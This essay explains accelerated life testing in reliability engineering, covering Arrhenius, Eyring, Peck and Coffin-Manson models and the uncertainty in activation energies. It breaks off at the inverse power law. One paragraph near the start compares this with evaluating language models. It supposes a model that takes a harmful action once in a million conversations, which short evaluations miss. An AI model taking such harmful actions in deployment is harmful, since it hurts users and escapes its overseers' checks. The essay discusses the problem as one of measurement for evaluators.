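# Why accelerated life testing requires a known failure mechanism, and what AI evaluation lacks

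## How a short test can predict a long life

Engineers use accelerated life testing to estimate how long a product will last in normal service from a test that takes only weeks or months. They run samples under harsher conditions than users will, or run them more often, so that failures come early. They use a formula to convert the lifetimes measured in the test into lifetimes in service. The conversion is sound only if the harsher conditions speed up the same process that would cause the product to fail in service, and do not introduce other causes of failure.

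Engineers usually accelerate a life test because they don't have time to run it under normal conditions. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. A test under normal conditions would cover at most a fifteenth of the required life. Wiksten and Swanson (1972), in *Accelerated Life Testing of Spacecraft Subsystems*, described a similar problem at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They expected future spacecraft to run for ten years or more, while the hardware took about three years to develop. They also had few units to test, since a planetary program typically built only three to six copies of a given electronic assembly.

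Testing more units helps little if few of them fail. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute, explains that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures. A test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than a test of 1,000 units with 2 failures. This makes the failure rates of reliable products harder to estimate. Memory chips have failure rates of a few parts per million per thousand hours. At one part per million, a thousand chips running day and night for eight months would produce about 0.006 failures on average. Engineers would almost certainly see no failures, and would learn neither the failure rate nor what eventually causes the chips to fail.

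Language models raise the same problem. A developer may evaluate a model for days or weeks before release, and people then use it for months, in far more conversations than any evaluation contains. Suppose a model takes some harmful action once in a million conversations. An evaluation of 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1 percent chance of catching it, while a service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily. Evaluators therefore have the same reason as the satellite engineer to make failures come sooner, for instance by using harder or more hostile prompts. But it is much less clear that they can convert the result into a rate for ordinary use, as the engineer can.

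### Failures and lifetimes

Engineers distinguish a failure mode, the way a product fails, from a failure mechanism, the process that leads to the failure. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs", such as a valve not opening, an engine not starting, or a program's timeout coming too early. Under Electropedia's *failure mechanism* (2015), an entry now marked obsolete, the process may be physical, chemical, logical or a combination. In a circuit board, for example, a short circuit is a failure mode, and the slow growth of a conducting filament across the insulation is a mechanism that can produce it. The distinction matters for testing because stress acts on mechanisms. Humidity may make the filament grow faster, but it need not affect a short circuit caused by a loose screw.

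A product's use conditions are the stress levels it is exposed to in normal service. A stressor is a variable, such as temperature, humidity or voltage, that engineers raise above its use level to make failures happen sooner.

Two units from the same production line rarely last equally long, so a prediction of life has to cover a whole population. A life distribution gives the fraction of units that will have failed by each age. NIST's example is an automotive fuel pump whose lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, a curve that reliability engineers often use:

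F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/8000)^1.5]

Here t is the number of hours in use. A driver who runs the pump 800 hours a year reaches 4,000 hours in five years, when F(t) is about 0.30, meaning about 30 percent of pumps have failed. The curve also gives the age by which a given fraction of pumps has failed, which is called a quantile. The 50 percent quantile, or median, of these pumps is about 6,270 hours, and the 1 percent quantile is about 370 hours. A company that pays for warranty repairs will care more about the early quantiles than about the median.

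Most life tests stop before every unit has failed. Statisticians call the survivors' lifetimes censored, because the test shows only that each survivor lasted at least as long as the test did. Leaving the survivors out would make the product look worse than it is, since they are the longest-lived units. Statisticians instead fit the life distribution to all the units, using the exact age at failure for each unit that failed and the probability of lasting beyond the end of the test for each survivor.

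### Running the product more often

Many products stand idle for most of their lives, so a laboratory can test them faster by running them more often, without adding any stress. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing-machine agitator bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week, or roughly 5,000 loads. A laboratory that washes 16 loads a day, or 112 a week, reaches that total 14 times as fast, and half the bearings will have failed after about 10 months. The engineers don't have to wait that long, because the first failures already provide useful information.

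Running a product continuously saves more time the longer it normally sits idle. ReliaSoft's *Introduction to Accelerated Life Testing*, a software vendor's manual, gives the example of a washer that normally runs 6 hours a week. Running it for all 168 hours shortens the test 28-fold. Metal fatigue tests save far more time. At 50 stress cycles per second, a million cycles take about five hours and a hundred million take about 20 days.

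This arithmetic works only if the number of cycles to failure does not depend on how fast the cycles are applied. Escobar and Meeker say that reciprocity holds when this condition is met. They cite a 1979 experiment on electrical insulation in which Johnston and colleagues raised the frequency of the applied voltage from 60 to 412 hertz. The insulation's life fell by a factor of about 6.9, the ratio of the two frequencies, as reciprocity requires.

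Heat is a common reason reciprocity fails. A toaster in a kitchen cools between uses. If the laboratory starts each cycle while the toaster is still hot, heat builds up, and the toaster no longer survives the same number of cycles as it would at home. The time a product needs to return to its resting state therefore limits how far a laboratory can raise the use rate. The washing machine at 16 loads a day has 90 minutes for each load, including cooling.

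A fast test can also overstate life, as it does for some parts of copying machines that last for more copies when the machine prints faster. In such cases engineers often calculate how much faster the test runs than normal use by raising the ratio of the two use rates to a power p, which they estimate by testing at two or more rates. Reciprocity is the case where p = 1, and even small departures from it matter. If p for the washing-machine bearing were 0.9, the test would run only about 10.8 times faster than life at home, and 10 months in the laboratory would correspond to a median life of about 9 years instead of 12.

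Spacecraft bearings show how hard it can be to rule out such effects. An oiled bearing runs on a thin film of lubricant whose thickness changes with speed. In principle, engineers can compensate by warming the oil to thin it until the ratio of film thickness to surface roughness is the same as in orbit. Lewis, Buttery and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerated Testing of Tribological Components*, list many reasons to distrust this calculation. For example, some space oils partly solidify under the pressure between ball and raceway, and the cage that holds the balls can soak up much of the free oil over months of storage. They conclude that accelerated tests of oiled or greased bearings remain highly likely to mislead. They are more hopeful about solid lubricants such as molybdenum disulfide, and about self-lubricating bearings, because speed seems to have little effect on their friction and wear.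 Even so, they want many more tests on whole bearings, with the cage monitored for instability throughout.

NASA's cautious standard for spacecraft mechanisms (2022) sets the length of a life test in cycles, at speeds, loads and temperatures representative of service. The test must run for at least twice the number of cycles expected over the mechanism's lifetime, or four times where a failure could kill someone. For example, a filter wheel on an orbiting observatory is expected to need 1,500 cycles in operation, 75 for running in, 11 for other tests and 10 spare. The total is 1,596, so the life test runs for 3,192 cycles. The doubling allows for differences between units, which a single test cannot measure, but it does not make the wheel fail sooner. The test saves time mostly by leaving out the periods when the wheel would be standing still.

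However, parts can also deteriorate while idle. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list ignoring idle time among the pitfalls of accelerated testing. A bearing that takes 12 years to reach 5,000 loads has much longer to rust than a laboratory bearing that reaches the same number in 10 months.

### Raising the stress

Computer servers already run more or less continuously, so a laboratory cannot gain anything by running them more often. For products like these, engineers raise a stressor instead. (They may also do so only to find weak points, as in highly accelerated life testing, or HALT, which gives no estimate of life.) To turn the result into a prediction they need the acceleration factor, AF, which is life at use conditions divided by life at test conditions. The simplest assumption is that stress rescales time:

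T(test) = T(use) / AF

Every quantile of life then shrinks by the same factor. Suppose a stressor had an acceleration factor of 10 for NIST's fuel pumps. The 1 percent quantile would fall from 370 hours to 37, and the median from 6,270 hours to 627. The 30 percent of pumps that fail within 4,000 hours on the road would fail within 400 hours on test. An engineer who knew the factor could multiply every age on the test curve by 10 to get the curve for normal use.

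In what NIST calls true acceleration, a product fails in the same ways as in service, only sooner. This assumption can be false. In metal fatigue, lifetimes typically vary more at low stress than at high stress, so no single acceleration factor fits both the early failures and the median. Escobar and Meeker warn that an analyst who ignores this may overestimate life at low stress. The factor is also specific to one failure mechanism, and Wiksten and Swanson found no stress that would speed up all the mechanisms in an electronic assembly equally.

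Even with a single mechanism, the test usually has to extrapolate twice. An experiment that Hooper and Amster analyzed in 1990 shows both steps. The purpose, according to the notes to the *devicea* data set, was to find out whether an electronic device would meet its failure-rate target through 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10 °C. The test lasted at most 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Escobar and Meeker give the counts:

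| Temperature | Units tested | Units failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 |
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 |

The analysts had to extrapolate in stress, because all 33 failures happened at 40 °C or above and the target is for 10 °C. The 30 survivors at 10 °C are weak evidence, since if 5 percent of devices failed within 5,000 hours at that temperature, a batch of 30 would still show no failures about one time in five. The analysts also had to extrapolate in time, from 5,000 hours to 30,000. For both extrapolations, they needed a formula for the effect of temperature (here the Arrhenius model, which comes from chemistry) and an assumed shape for the life distribution.

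A good fit to the data supports the formula only across the range of stresses where there are data. ReliaSoft points out that infinitely many curves can connect a single point at high stress to the use level, and that engineers need at least two high stress levels to begin fitting one. Additional high levels narrow the choice further, but they seldom reveal much about the formula near use conditions, where hardly anything fails during the test.

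Meeker, Escobar and Zayac tested metal springs for up to 5 million cycles, then estimated how many cycles it would take for 10 percent to fail at a compression of 20 thousandths of an inch. The estimate depended heavily on how they modeled the effect of compression. It was 900 million cycles when they related life to the logarithm of the compression distance, and 84 million when they used the distance itself. The data favored the logarithm but could not rule out the alternative. The engineers' experience with similar materials and the same failure mode made the logarithm more credible.

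Sometimes a formula's error is obvious. In an analysis of light-emitting diodes, statisticians added a term for the joint effect of temperature and current, which improved the fit at high stress. But the formula then predicted shorter lives under the milder conditions of normal use than in the test. By contrast, an error of a factor of ten in a plausible direction would have gone unnoticed. Escobar and Meeker therefore want the formula to rest on detailed physical or chemical knowledge of how the stressor acts on the mechanism, though they admit that engineers often lack this knowledge and rely on past experience. They also agree with the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who argued in 1977 that an accelerated test may be a company's only option, but that this is no reason to believe the result.

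## Temperature: the Arrhenius and Eyring models

Heat speeds up many of the processes that wear products out, such as corrosion and the weakening of adhesives, so temperature is one of the stressors that engineers raise most often. The formula they usually apply comes from Svante Arrhenius, who worked out from observations in the late 1800s how the rate of a simple chemical reaction depends on temperature:

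R = γ exp(−Ea / kT)

Here R is the reaction rate, γ is a constant for the material, and T is the temperature in kelvin (Celsius plus 273.15). Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy and equals 1/11,605 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, the minimum energy the reaction needs. At room temperature kT is only about 0.025 eV, so a reaction with an activation energy of 0.5 eV needs about twenty times the typical thermal energy. Few molecules have that much at any moment, but their number rises steeply as the material warms, and more steeply when the activation energy is higher.

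### From a reaction rate to an acceleration factor

Suppose a glued joint fails once a chemical reaction has taken away half its strength. If heat makes the reaction run ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the joint reaches that point in a tenth of the time. The acceleration factor is therefore the reaction rate in the test divided by the rate in use. The constant γ cancels, which leaves

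AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The reaction does not have to run at a steady pace. Escobar and Meeker work through a case in which the damage D grows quickly at first and then levels off toward a limit D∞:

D(t) = D∞[1 − exp(−Rt)]

If the product fails when the damage reaches a level D_f, its life is −(1/R) ln(1 − D_f/D∞). Life is still inversely proportional to R, so heating the product shortens every lifetime by the same factor.

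Escobar and Meeker apply the formula to an adhesive-bonded power element designed for use at 50 °C, which engineers were considering testing at 120 °C. Experience with the product suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. The acceleration factor is 12.9 at 0.4 eV, 24.5 at 0.5 eV and 46.4 at 0.6 eV. Surviving 1,000 hours in the test would therefore be equivalent to about a year and a half of use at the lowest activation energy and more than five years at the highest. The temperatures must be in kelvin because the formula depends on how far they are from absolute zero. Entering 50 and 120 instead, with an activation energy of 0.5 eV, would give a factor above 10^29.

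Most degradation takes several steps, each with its own rate and activation energy. A single activation energy can describe the whole process if one step is so much slower than the others that it determines the overall rate at every temperature from use to test. Suppose a part fails after two steps in succession. At 50 °C, the first takes 1,000 hours and the second takes 10. If the first has an activation energy of 1.0 eV and the second 0.3 eV, then at 120 °C they take about 1.7 and 1.5 hours, and neither dominates. An engineer who multiplied the 120 °C total of 3.1 hours by 598, the acceleration factor for 1.0 eV, would predict a life of about 1,880 hours at 50 °C, when the part would actually last 1,010.

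Escobar and Meeker say that in most applications engineers cannot fully verify that one step limits the rate. In most accelerated tests, they prefer to call Ea a quasi-activation energy, since it describes how the whole process responds to heat and need not be the energy barrier of any one reaction. They also warn that the Arrhenius formula holds over only a limited range of temperatures and fails where reactions with different activation energies compete. Still, the formula has worked well in some applications. Wayne Nelson, who wrote a textbook on accelerated testing, said in 1990 that engineers should suspect motor insulation data that do not fit it.

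### The Eyring model

Arrhenius had no theory to explain his formula. Henry Eyring and other chemists later supplied one, and it adds a second temperature term:

R = γ T^m exp(−Ea / kT)

The exponent m depends on the details of the reaction, and engineers have typically fixed it at a value between 0 and 1. At m = 0 the formula is the Arrhenius one. The acceleration factor becomes

AF = (T_test / T_use)^m × exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

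The Eyring model's extra term makes only a modest difference, because the test raises the temperature in kelvin by a small proportion. Escobar and Meeker describe a failure mechanism in a chip's metallization, the thin metal tracks that carry current between its parts. The device normally runs at 90 °C and is tested at 160 °C, and the activation energy is about 1.2 eV. The Arrhenius model gives an acceleration factor of 491. With m = 1, the Eyring model multiplies this by 433.15/363.15, or about 1.19, which gives 586.

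This comparison exaggerates the difference between the models because it uses the same activation energy in both. When engineers estimate the activation energy from test data, the T^m term in the Eyring model accounts for part of the measured effect of heat, so the fitted Ea is lower. Suppose the metallization lasts about 15 times as long at 160 °C as at 200 °C. The Arrhenius model fits that ratio with an activation energy of 1.20 eV, and the Eyring model with 1.16 eV. Extrapolating from 160 °C down to 90 °C then gives a factor of 491 with the Arrhenius model and 479 with the Eyring model. The gap has shrunk from 19 percent to between 2 and 3 percent, and the Eyring factor is now the smaller one.

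Escobar and Meeker say that only an extremely large data set could separate m from Ea. Engineers therefore often drop the extra term. If they know m from the physics of the reaction, keeping the term may improve the extrapolation. If they don't, assuming a positive m is cautious because it gives a shorter predicted life at use temperature.

### Estimating the activation energy: Device-A

Hooper and Amster studied an electronic device, known as Device-A, that was meant to run at 10 °C but failed in the test only at 40 °C and above. The forecast for 10 °C therefore depends heavily on the estimate of Ea, which determines the fitted effect of temperature.

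ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model*, a worked example for reliability software, reproduces the fit from Meeker and Escobar's 1998 textbook. They assumed that the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.98 at every temperature and a mean that follows the Arrhenius formula:

mean of ln(life in hours) = −13.469 + 0.6279 × 11,605/T

The 0.6279 is the activation energy in electronvolts. The model fits reasonably well at the temperatures where units failed. It predicts that about 9.5 percent of units fail within 5,000 hours at 40 °C, 55 percent at 60 °C and 92 percent at 80 °C, while the observed shares were 10, 45 and 93 percent. At 10 °C, it predicts a median life of about 212,000 hours, or 24 years, with about 0.09 percent of devices failing by 10,000 hours and 2.3 percent by 30,000 hours. Because failures would become much more frequent with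 age, a company that extended the failure rate of the first 10,000 hours to the next 20,000 would badly underestimate its repairs.

These percentages are much less certain than they look, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the activation energy runs from 0.47 to 0.79 eV. Going from 40 °C to 10 °C lengthens life by a factor of 6.3 at the lower end of that interval and 22 at the upper end. If the fitted life at 40 °C and the spread of lifetimes stay the same, the share of devices failing by 30,000 hours at 10 °C is 8.6 percent at the lower end and 0.4 percent at the upper end.

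The interval also reflects only sampling variation. It assumes that the same mechanism, with the same activation energy, operates at 10 °C and at 80 °C. The 30 survivors at 10 °C barely test this assumption, because even with the lower activation energy the expected number of failures among them is only about 0.02.

### Each mechanism has its own activation energy

A chip can fail through several mechanisms, and heat affects each one differently. In electromigration, the current pushes metal atoms along a track until a gap opens. In dielectric breakdown, a conducting path forms through the thin oxide layer that insulates a transistor's gate. Sodium ions left over from manufacturing can also drift through the oxide and spoil its insulation.

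*Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models* (Blish and Durrant, 2000), written for the chip industry's research consortium, SEMATECH, collects the activation energies that specialists from SEMATECH's member companies accepted. The last column below applies the Arrhenius formula to a test at 125 °C and use at 55 °C. It covers only temperature, although tests for several of these mechanisms also raise voltage, current or humidity.

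| Mechanism | Activation energy (eV) | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Electromigration, aluminum with a little silicon | 0.5 to 0.6 | 22 to 42 |
| Electromigration, aluminum-copper | 0.7 to 0.9 | 78 to 269 |
| Corrosion of aluminum by chlorides | 0.7 to 0.8 | 78 to 145 |
| Breakdown of sound gate oxide | 0.6 to 0.9 | 42 to 269 |
| Breakdown at oxide defects | about 0.3 | 6.5 |
| Drift of sodium ions | 0.75 to 1.8 | 106 to 73,000 |
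| Hot-carrier damage | −0.1 to −0.2 | 0.54 to 0.29 |

Hot-carrier damage has a negative activation energy, so it gets worse as the chip gets colder. The carriers are electrons (or the gaps they leave, called holes) that pick up speed as they cross a transistor. Some gain enough energy to enter the gate oxide and damage it, which usually makes the transistor slower. Atoms in a cold crystal vibrate less and scatter electrons less often, so more electrons reach damaging speeds. Engineers therefore accelerate this mechanism by cooling the chip. In Blish and Durrant's example, testing at −40 °C instead of the normal operating temperature of 50 °C shortens the chip's life 8-fold. Raising one current, which tracks the number of energetic carriers, from 1 to 10 microamperes shortens it another 1,000-fold.

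Heat can also both speed up and slow down the same failure mechanism. In stress migration, mechanical tension in a metal track pulls atoms out of place and leaves gaps. Heat makes the atoms more mobile, but it also relaxes the tension by bringing the metal closer to the temperature at which the manufacturer deposited it. The damage is usually fastest somewhere between 150 and 250 °C. Blish and Durrant calculate that heating the metal from 50 to 150 °C speeds up the atoms' movement 105-fold, but that the lower tension reduces the acceleration factor to about 30 if the metal is stress-free at 300 °C.

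Even for one mechanism, the activation energy depends on the material and on stresses other than temperature. Adding copper to aluminum raises the activation energy for electromigration, as the table shows. For gate-oxide breakdown, Blish and Durrant favor a model in which the electric field across the oxide helps break its chemical bonds. Each additional megavolt per centimeter lowers the activation energy by about 0.07 eV, so a test at high voltage may give a lower activation energy than the one that applies in normal use.

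Such differences help explain why published activation energies vary so widely. Pecht (1993), in *The Influence of Temperature on Microelectronic Device Failure Mechanisms*, a study for the US Army, lists values from 0.3 to 2.1 eV for oxide breakdown. Between 125 and 55 °C, the acceleration factor is 6.5 at the lowest value and about 470,000 at the highest. Pecht concludes that reliability predictions based on such values have little meaning. He also says that a change of 0.1 eV can alter the predicted life tenfold, but this overstates the effect for an ordinary extrapolation from a test result. Over the same temperature range, 0.1 eV changes the predicted life by a factor of about 1.9, and a tenfold change takes about 0.37 eV. For several mechanisms on Pecht's list, published values differ by more than 0.37 eV.

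### The dispute over 0.7 eV

Chip makers nevertheless often use one activation energy for a whole device. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* describes running chips for 1,000 hours at 125 °C, or an equivalent test, and converting the result to use at 55 °C. An activation energy of 0.7 eV gives an acceleration factor of 77. The company multiplies the number of chips, the test hours and this factor to get equivalent hours in service, then calculates an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of failures.

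The conversion matters most when nothing fails, which is the result a manufacturer wants. In a talk at a NASA workshop, Chen (2023) described a standard qualification test in which 77 parts from each of three production lots must run for 1,000 hours without a failure. The parts run for 231,000 hours in total, which a factor of 77 converts to about 18 million hours at 55 °C. Assuming a constant failure rate, an engineer could then say with 60 percent confidence that the rate is below about 50 failures per billion hours. The same test would give a limit of about 610 with an activation energy of 0.3 eV and about 8 with 1.0 eV. The engineer cannot tell from the test which activation energy is right, since there are no failed parts to examine. Chen warned that passing such a test does not necessarily show that a part will last as long as a particular use requires, because that depends on the failure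 mechanisms and the environment.

Pecht objects to giving a device any single activation energy. He reports that heat accelerates a chip's failure mechanisms by factors from 6.5 to 503, almost exactly what the Arrhenius formula gives for activation energies of 0.3 and 1.0 eV between 55 and 125 °C. Averaging such different energies can make the predicted failure rate badly wrong. Suppose a chip has a failure rate of 1,000 per billion hours at 125 °C, half from a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.3 eV and half from one with 1.0 eV. At 55 °C the first would cause about 77 failures per billion hours and the second about 1. An engineer who used 0.7 eV for both would predict 13, a sixth of the true rate.

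Pecht gives the example of a device that fails mainly through hot-carrier damage, for which he cites an activation energy of −0.06 eV. Cooling this device from 125 to 55 °C would shorten its life by about 30 percent. A designer who assumed 0.7 eV would expect the same cooling to lengthen its life about 78-fold, and would pay for a cooling system to achieve this. Pecht blamed *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment*, the US military's handbook, for spreading the belief that cooler electronics are always more reliable. In most of the handbook's models for chips, temperature raised the failure rate exponentially and was often the only stress that mattered.

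It is less clear how often designers face this situation. Blish and Durrant mention reports that heat speeds up hot-carrier damage in chips that run below 2.5 volts. *Part Selection and Management Based on Reliability Assessment for Die-Level Failure Mechanisms* (Sangepu, 2023) cites later values from an industry standard that also suggest this. In p-channel transistors, the activation energy is negative when the gate is longer than 0.25 micrometers and positive, from 0.1 to 0.4 eV, when it is shorter. In n-channel transistors, it ranges from −0.2 to 0.4 eV. Pecht's warning about cooling thus applies mainly to older designs, but his objection to using a single value still holds, because even the sign can differ between transistors.

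JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, tells engineers in *Methods for Calculating Failure Rates in Units of FITs* (2021) to take activation energies from prior knowledge or failure analysis, and allows a default if they cannot determine one. A default of 0.7 eV is reasonable as a convention for reporting test results. A manufacturer with no failures to analyze has to assume some value, and 0.7 eV lies within or at the edge of the accepted ranges for sound gate oxide, aluminum-copper tracks and corrosion. If all manufacturers use the same value, customers can also compare the results of identical tests, because the same factor multiplies each of them. But the convention gives no reason to think that a particular chip will last as long as the calculation implies. The calculation particularly overstates the life of chips with oxide defects, whose failures heat accelerates only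 about 6.5-fold.

Where engineers do know the mechanisms, they can treat each one separately. JEDEC's *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (JEP122H, 2016) lists activation energies or acceleration factors by mechanism. According to JEDEC's online catalog, *Standards & Documents Search*, users should combine the mechanisms by summing their failure rates. As in the example of the chip with two mechanisms, an engineer converts each mechanism's rate to use conditions with its own factor and then adds the results. The engineer must therefore know which mechanism caused each failure in the test.

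Even when the failure mechanism is known, estimates of a part's life can vary widely. Sangepu tried to estimate the lives of commercial parts from JEP122H and found its ranges too broad to give good estimates. The standard also omits the scaling constants needed to calculate a life in hours, because they differ between manufacturing processes. For gate-oxide breakdown, it gives an activation energy of 0.6 to 0.9 eV, the same range Blish and Durrant had given sixteen years earlier. With that range, an engineer who tests at 125 °C for use at 55 °C must choose an acceleration factor between 42 and 269.

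## Humidity, thermal cycling and voltage: Peck, Coffin-Manson and the inverse power law

Other stresses often matter more than heat. A chip in a plastic package may corrode because moisture gets in, a solder joint may crack because the device warms and cools every day, and insulation may break down under the voltage across it. Engineers have a separate formula for each mechanism. All three formulas raise the ratio of test stress to use stress to a power, so the predicted life depends heavily on an exponent that engineers have to estimate from data.

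### Humidity: Peck's model

Manufacturers seal most chips in epoxy because it costs less than an airtight package, but water vapor diffuses through epoxy. Moisture that reaches the chip's surface makes the insulation between neighboring aluminum tracks more conductive, and the voltage between the tracks then corrodes the metal.

The usual test holds powered chips at 85 °C and 85 percent relative humidity for 1,000 hours. Such conditions never occur in nature, as *Characterizing the Natural Temperature and Humidity Environment Severity* (2017) points out. Manufacturers at first used the test only to check designs and processing, without working out what it implied about life in service. In 1986 D. Stewart Peck, in *Comprehensive Model for Humidity Testing Correlation*, used published test results to fit a formula that makes the conversion:

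AF = (RH_test / RH_use)^n × exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

RH is the relative humidity, and the second part is the Arrhenius factor for temperature. Peck gathered 61 results, nearly all from studies that had measured the median life of similar chips under two conditions, one of them 85 °C and 85 percent humidity. He divided one median by the other, which canceled many differences between studies and let him compare chips run at 5 volts with chips run at 70. The best fit had n = 2.66 and an activation energy of 0.79 eV.

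With n rounded to 2.7, the standard test ages a chip about 266 times as fast as use at 30 °C and 60 percent humidity. Temperature contributes a factor of 104 and humidity only 2.6. A thousand hours in the test would then represent about 30 years of use. If the activation energy were 0.6 eV, the overall factor would be 87 and the same test would represent about 10 years.

Other pairs of constants fitted Peck's data almost equally well, such as n = 2.5 with 0.81 eV and n = 3 with 0.77 eV. The choice hardly matters for use at 30 °C and 60 percent humidity, where all three pairs give factors between 263 and 279. But at 20 percent humidity, they give factors from about 4,400 to 7,100. None of Peck's epoxy data came from below 50 percent humidity.

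Peck also used the formula to design shorter tests. By then, typical chips had a median life of about 5,000 hours in the standard test, so running it for 1,000 hours caught only the defective ones. He proposed testing for 20 hours at 140 °C and 100 percent humidity instead. Such shortcuts have a limit, because epoxy lets in water much faster above its glass transition, the temperature at which it softens. In one product with a transition at 145 °C, chips tested at 150 °C failed several times sooner than the formula predicted.

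Five years later, Hallberg and Peck (1991), in *Recent Humidity Accelerations, a Base for Testing Standards*, revised the constants. They dropped results published before 1979, when laboratories often used home-made equipment, and collected 87 data points from later work. The new fit had n = 3.0 and an activation energy of 0.9 eV. With these constants, the acceleration factor in the example above rises from 266 to 564, and the same thousand hours represent 64 years. The change probably reflects better chips as well as better data. Epoxy by then contained less chlorine, which promotes corrosion, and the longer-lived products tended to have higher activation energies. The constants therefore depend on the materials in use when the tests were run. Schenkelberg, in *Temperature and Humidity Accelerated Life Testing*, recommends fitting them to one's own product and warns that Peck's formula applies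 only to moisture failures of epoxy-molded chips.

The humidity term has little theory behind it. Blish and Durrant list four formulas for corrosion. They call the choice largely a matter of personal preference, because there are too few data to distinguish between them. The table shows how much the humidity term alone contributes in three of the formulas for a test at 85 percent humidity.

| How life depends on humidity (RH in percent) | Factor for use at 60% | Factor for use at 20% |
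|---|---|---|
| RH^−2.7 (Peck) | 2.6 | 50 |
| exp(300/RH) | 4.4 | 96,000 |
| exp(−0.12 RH) | 20 | 2,400 |

Hallberg and Peck found that their formula fitted their data best, but the comparison was uneven because they refitted only their own constants and used the other formulas' constants as published. Blish and Durrant cite a 1994 comparison that favored the last formula in the table. More tests in dry air would help, but they take too long. Hallberg and Peck's most extreme results, including one at 20 percent humidity, came from bare chips with a median life of only 15 hours in the standard test. Chips sealed in epoxy would have lasted longer than the experiment.

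Modern chips produce more heat, which makes the relative humidity at the chip's surface lower than in the air around the package. Armagan, Padiyar and colleagues (2017) note in *Test method for moisture-driven failure* that this reduces the acceleration. If a chip runs 10 °C hotter than a test chamber at 85 °C and 85 percent humidity, the humidity at its surface falls to about 58 percent. By Peck's formula, the extra heat doubles the corrosion rate but the drier air cuts it by almost two-thirds, so the chip corrodes nearly 30 percent more slowly than it would at the chamber's temperature and humidity.

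### Heating and cooling: the Coffin-Manson model

Materials expand when they warm and contract when they cool. If a part cannot move freely, for example because it is bonded to a material that expands less, each cycle strains it, and after enough cycles it cracks. Switching electronics on and off can crack solder joints this way, and the heat of take-off can start cracks in the fan disks of jet engines.

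The standard formula grew out of research on metals at high temperature. *Thermal-Fatigue Crack-Growth Characteristics and Mechanical Strain Cycling Behavior* (Smith and Smith, 1960) credits S. S. Manson with first suggesting that the number of cycles to failure falls as a power of the plastic strain (the deformation that does not spring back) in each cycle. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, lists Manson's paper under 1953 and one by L. F. Coffin under 1954. Coffin clamped the ends of stainless-steel samples to stop them expanding, then repeatedly heated and cooled them. Other experiments mechanically strained a series of materials at constant temperature, and an exponent of 2 fitted well every time.

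Engineers can rarely measure the plastic strain inside a finished product. They use the temperature range of the cycle, ΔT, in its place:

AF = (ΔT_test / ΔT_use)^b

Here the acceleration factor compares numbers of cycles. Suppose a device warms and cools by 40 °C once a day in use and by 100 °C in each test cycle, a range 2.5 times as wide. Wayne Nelson's textbook suggests that b is about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic that encapsulates chips. The acceleration factor is about 6 in the first case and 98 in the second, so 1,000 test cycles would stand for 17 years of daily use or for 267. Blish and Durrant give exponents for three groups of materials found in chips and their packages:

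| Material | Exponent b | Factor for a range 2.5 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Ductile metals, such as solder | 1 to 3 | 2.5 to 16 |
| Hard alloys, such as the gold-aluminum compounds in wire bonds | 3 to 5 | 16 to 98 |
| Brittle materials, such as silicon and glass | 6 to 9 | 244 to 3,800 |

One package may contain all of these materials, so no single factor describes what a thermal cycling test does to it.

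The formula also assumes that the whole temperature range causes plastic strain, but the first part of each swing may only stretch the material elastically, which does no lasting harm. Blish and Durrant subtract that part from both ranges. If the elastic part were 20 °C in the example, the ratio would be 80/20, or 4, and the acceleration factor for b = 2 would be 16 instead of 6. Leaving out the correction is cautious because it shortens the predicted life. Engineers usually leave it out when the elastic part is small.

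The speed of the cycle and its peak temperature can matter too. *The Failure of Structural Metals Subjected to Strain-Cycling Conditions* reports that in the alloy Inconel, the frequency of cycling had a pronounced effect on life above about 700 °C. When the strain per cycle was low, slower cycles caused failure after fewer repetitions. Escobar and Meeker give an extended formula, which for the acceleration factor becomes

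AF = (ΔT_test / ΔT_use)^b × (f_test / f_use)^c × exp[(Ea/k)(1/Tmax_use − 1/Tmax_test)]

Here f is the number of cycles per day and Tmax is the peak temperature in kelvin. The exponent c is positive if fast cycling does more damage per cycle, for example because heat builds up. In solder it is usually about −1/3, because a slow cycle gives the metal more time to creep, or deform gradually under load. K. C. Norris and A. H. Landzberg introduced this kind of correction at IBM in 1969.

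Suppose the device in the example fails at a solder joint with b = 2. The test runs 24 cycles a day and peaks at 100 °C, compared with one cycle a day and a peak of 60 °C in use. The wider temperature range gives an acceleration factor of 6.25, which the faster cycling reduces to 2.2. If Ea is 0.1 eV, the hotter peak raises it to about 3.1. With 24 times as many cycles a day, one month of testing is equivalent to about 6 years of use, rather than the 12.5 years given by the simple formula.

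Experiments on several metals support the power law for plastic strain, but the evidence is weaker for finished products. Smith and Smith pointed out that Coffin's samples were under uniform stress, whereas cracks in real parts usually start where the stress changes steeply, and they left open whether the formula would be useful there. They heated the rims of steel disks and measured how the cracks grew. Of the four materials tested, a steel called A-286 was one of the two most durable when the rims were notched but one of the two least durable when they were not. So engineers cannot safely assume that a life measured on a simple sample applies to a part of another shape. The exponent may also change within a single cycle, for example if the plastic passes through its glass transition as it heats up.

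### Voltage: the inverse power law

For electrical insulation, engineers often assume that life is inversely proportional to a power of the voltage:

AF = (V_test / V_use)^p

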